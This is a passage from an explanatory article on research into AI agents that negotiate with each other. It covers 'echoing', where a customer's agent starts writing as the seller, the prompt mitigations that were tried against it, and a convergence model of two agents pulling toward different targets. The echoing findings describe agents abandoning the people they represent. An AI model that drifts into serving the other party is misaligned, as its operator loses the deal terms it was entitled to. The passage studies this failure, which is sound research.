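Models that reasoned before answering echoed almost as often as those that didn't (33% of conversations versus 38%), and changing the reasoning effort between low, medium and high made no difference. Model size didn't explain echoing either, since the small Llama models echoed less than several much larger ones.

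Agents playing customers echoed more often than those playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because training data emphasises the business side of such conversations. The chat format may also contribute, because the customer agent usually receives the seller's messages in the user role, where a customer's messages would normally appear.

On average, echoing began around the seventh or eighth turn. This may be because the agent's original instructions influence it less as the conversation gets longer. But most conversations ended within ten turns, so the agents were also closing the deal at that point, and confirming a booking is normally the hotel's job. A longer negotiation with a later closing stage would help separate the two explanations.

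With most models, agents playing doctor and patient echoed less often than those playing buyer and seller. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's clear authority helps both agents stay in their roles. Llama 3.1 8B's echoing rate, however, rose to 30%.

Stronger prompts helped some models but didn't solve the problem. The most explicit version told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed above 60% with every version. Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every reply worked better, bringing the rate down to about 9%, but that figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. Gemini models couldn't combine this format with their tools, so the method was never tested where it was most needed.

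Echoing can make an agent look like the leader while its operator gets a worse deal. A buyer's agent that starts to write as the seller will probably make more proposals and give more instructions, which would give it more control under the 1988 rules. A completed deal doesn't show that the agents kept their roles. About 93% of the conversations ended in a transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those. They argue that echoing leads to worse terms for one side, which seems likely, but they measured how often agents lost their roles, not how much money the customers lost.

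### Two agents that pull in different directions

Three of the same researchers, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), worked out what should happen in a simplified case where both agents keep their roles and pursue their goals to the end. In *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, they assume that two agents take turns revising the same list of numbers. Each agent has its own target and moves the list part of the way toward it at every turn.

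With the chairs, the list could be a single number, the delivery date in a shared draft contract. The shop wants the 10th and the factory the 30th. (Their limits don't matter here, because the model has none.) If the draft says d, then the agents change it to

d − a(d − 10) on the shop's turn, and

d − b(d − 30) on the factory's turn,

where a and b are the fractions of the remaining distance that each agent covers. Let a be 0.3 and b be 0.1, and let the draft begin at the 20th. The shop's agent moves it to 17, the factory's agent back to 18.3, the shop's agent to 15.8 and the factory's agent to 17.2. Eventually, the draft moves back and forth between about 13.8 and 15.4.

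If both agents take smaller steps but keep the same ratio between them, the two values approach each other and the draft settles at

(a × 10 + b × 30) / (a + b),

which is 15 March. The shop misses its target by five days and the factory misses by 15. The agent that pulls three times as hard ends up three times as close, and the starting date makes no difference. On Ko and Geiping's measure, the shop's agent would have a dominance of 0.5 if each agent reached its own target in self-play.

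The full version has many numbers, and each agent has a matrix in place of a or b. If w* and u* are the two targets, Δ is the gap between them (u* − w*), S_W and S_U are the matrices and S is their sum, then with very small steps the second agent's squared error settles at

Δᵀ S_W S⁻² S_W Δ.

The first agent's error has S_U in place of S_W, so each agent's error depends on how hard the other agent pulls. These matrices come from the worked examples in each agent's prompt, and an agent pulls harder in directions where its examples vary more.

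Different agents can therefore lead on different issues. Suppose the draft also contains a price, and the factory's agent pulls three times as hard on price as the shop's agent. The price will then settle three quarters of the way towards the factory's target, while the date will settle three quarters of the way towards the shop's.

In some cases, one agent does reach its target. If b is 1, the factory's agent changes the draft back to the 30th on every turn, however far the shop's agent has moved it, so the factory gets the date it wants whenever its agent has the last word. Cosentino and colleagues work out the general conditions for such one-sided results.

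### Do language models behave like this?

Cosentino and colleagues trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to take steps of this kind, then tested the two-sided case on them. The errors settled close to the predicted values. In 1,000 further interactions, the errors were larger when the angle between the two targets was wider.

They also used GPT-5-mini, but report results only for the one-sided case. The favoured agent reached its target and the other didn't, with a success rate of 100% for each of three kinds of gap between the targets. This supports the theory less strongly than the success rate suggests, because the prompt contained the data, the current numbers and the formula for the direction of the next step. GPT-5-mini did the calculation and returned a list of numbers, and an ordinary program moved the draft. The test shows that the model can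 follow the formula accurately, but not that a language model bargaining in sentences would move a fixed fraction of the way to its target at each turn.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would. In the theory, each agent's target and the strength of its pull never change, and each step depends only on the latest draft. Neither agent can accept, walk away, bluff or discover the other's limit. Real negotiators tend to concede less as they approach their limits, whereas an agent in this model never concedes and only undoes part of what the other has done. An agent that echoes its partner would also have the wrong target.

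Still, we could test the theory's prediction with ordinary agents. If the shop's agent pulls three times as hard as the factory's, moving the shop's target from 10 to 14 March should move the settled date from the 15th to the 18th, and moving the factory's target by the same four days should move it by only one. If the settled date follows the shop's target for small changes but stops moving beyond a certain point, the factory's agent is probably defending a limit, which the equations leave out.
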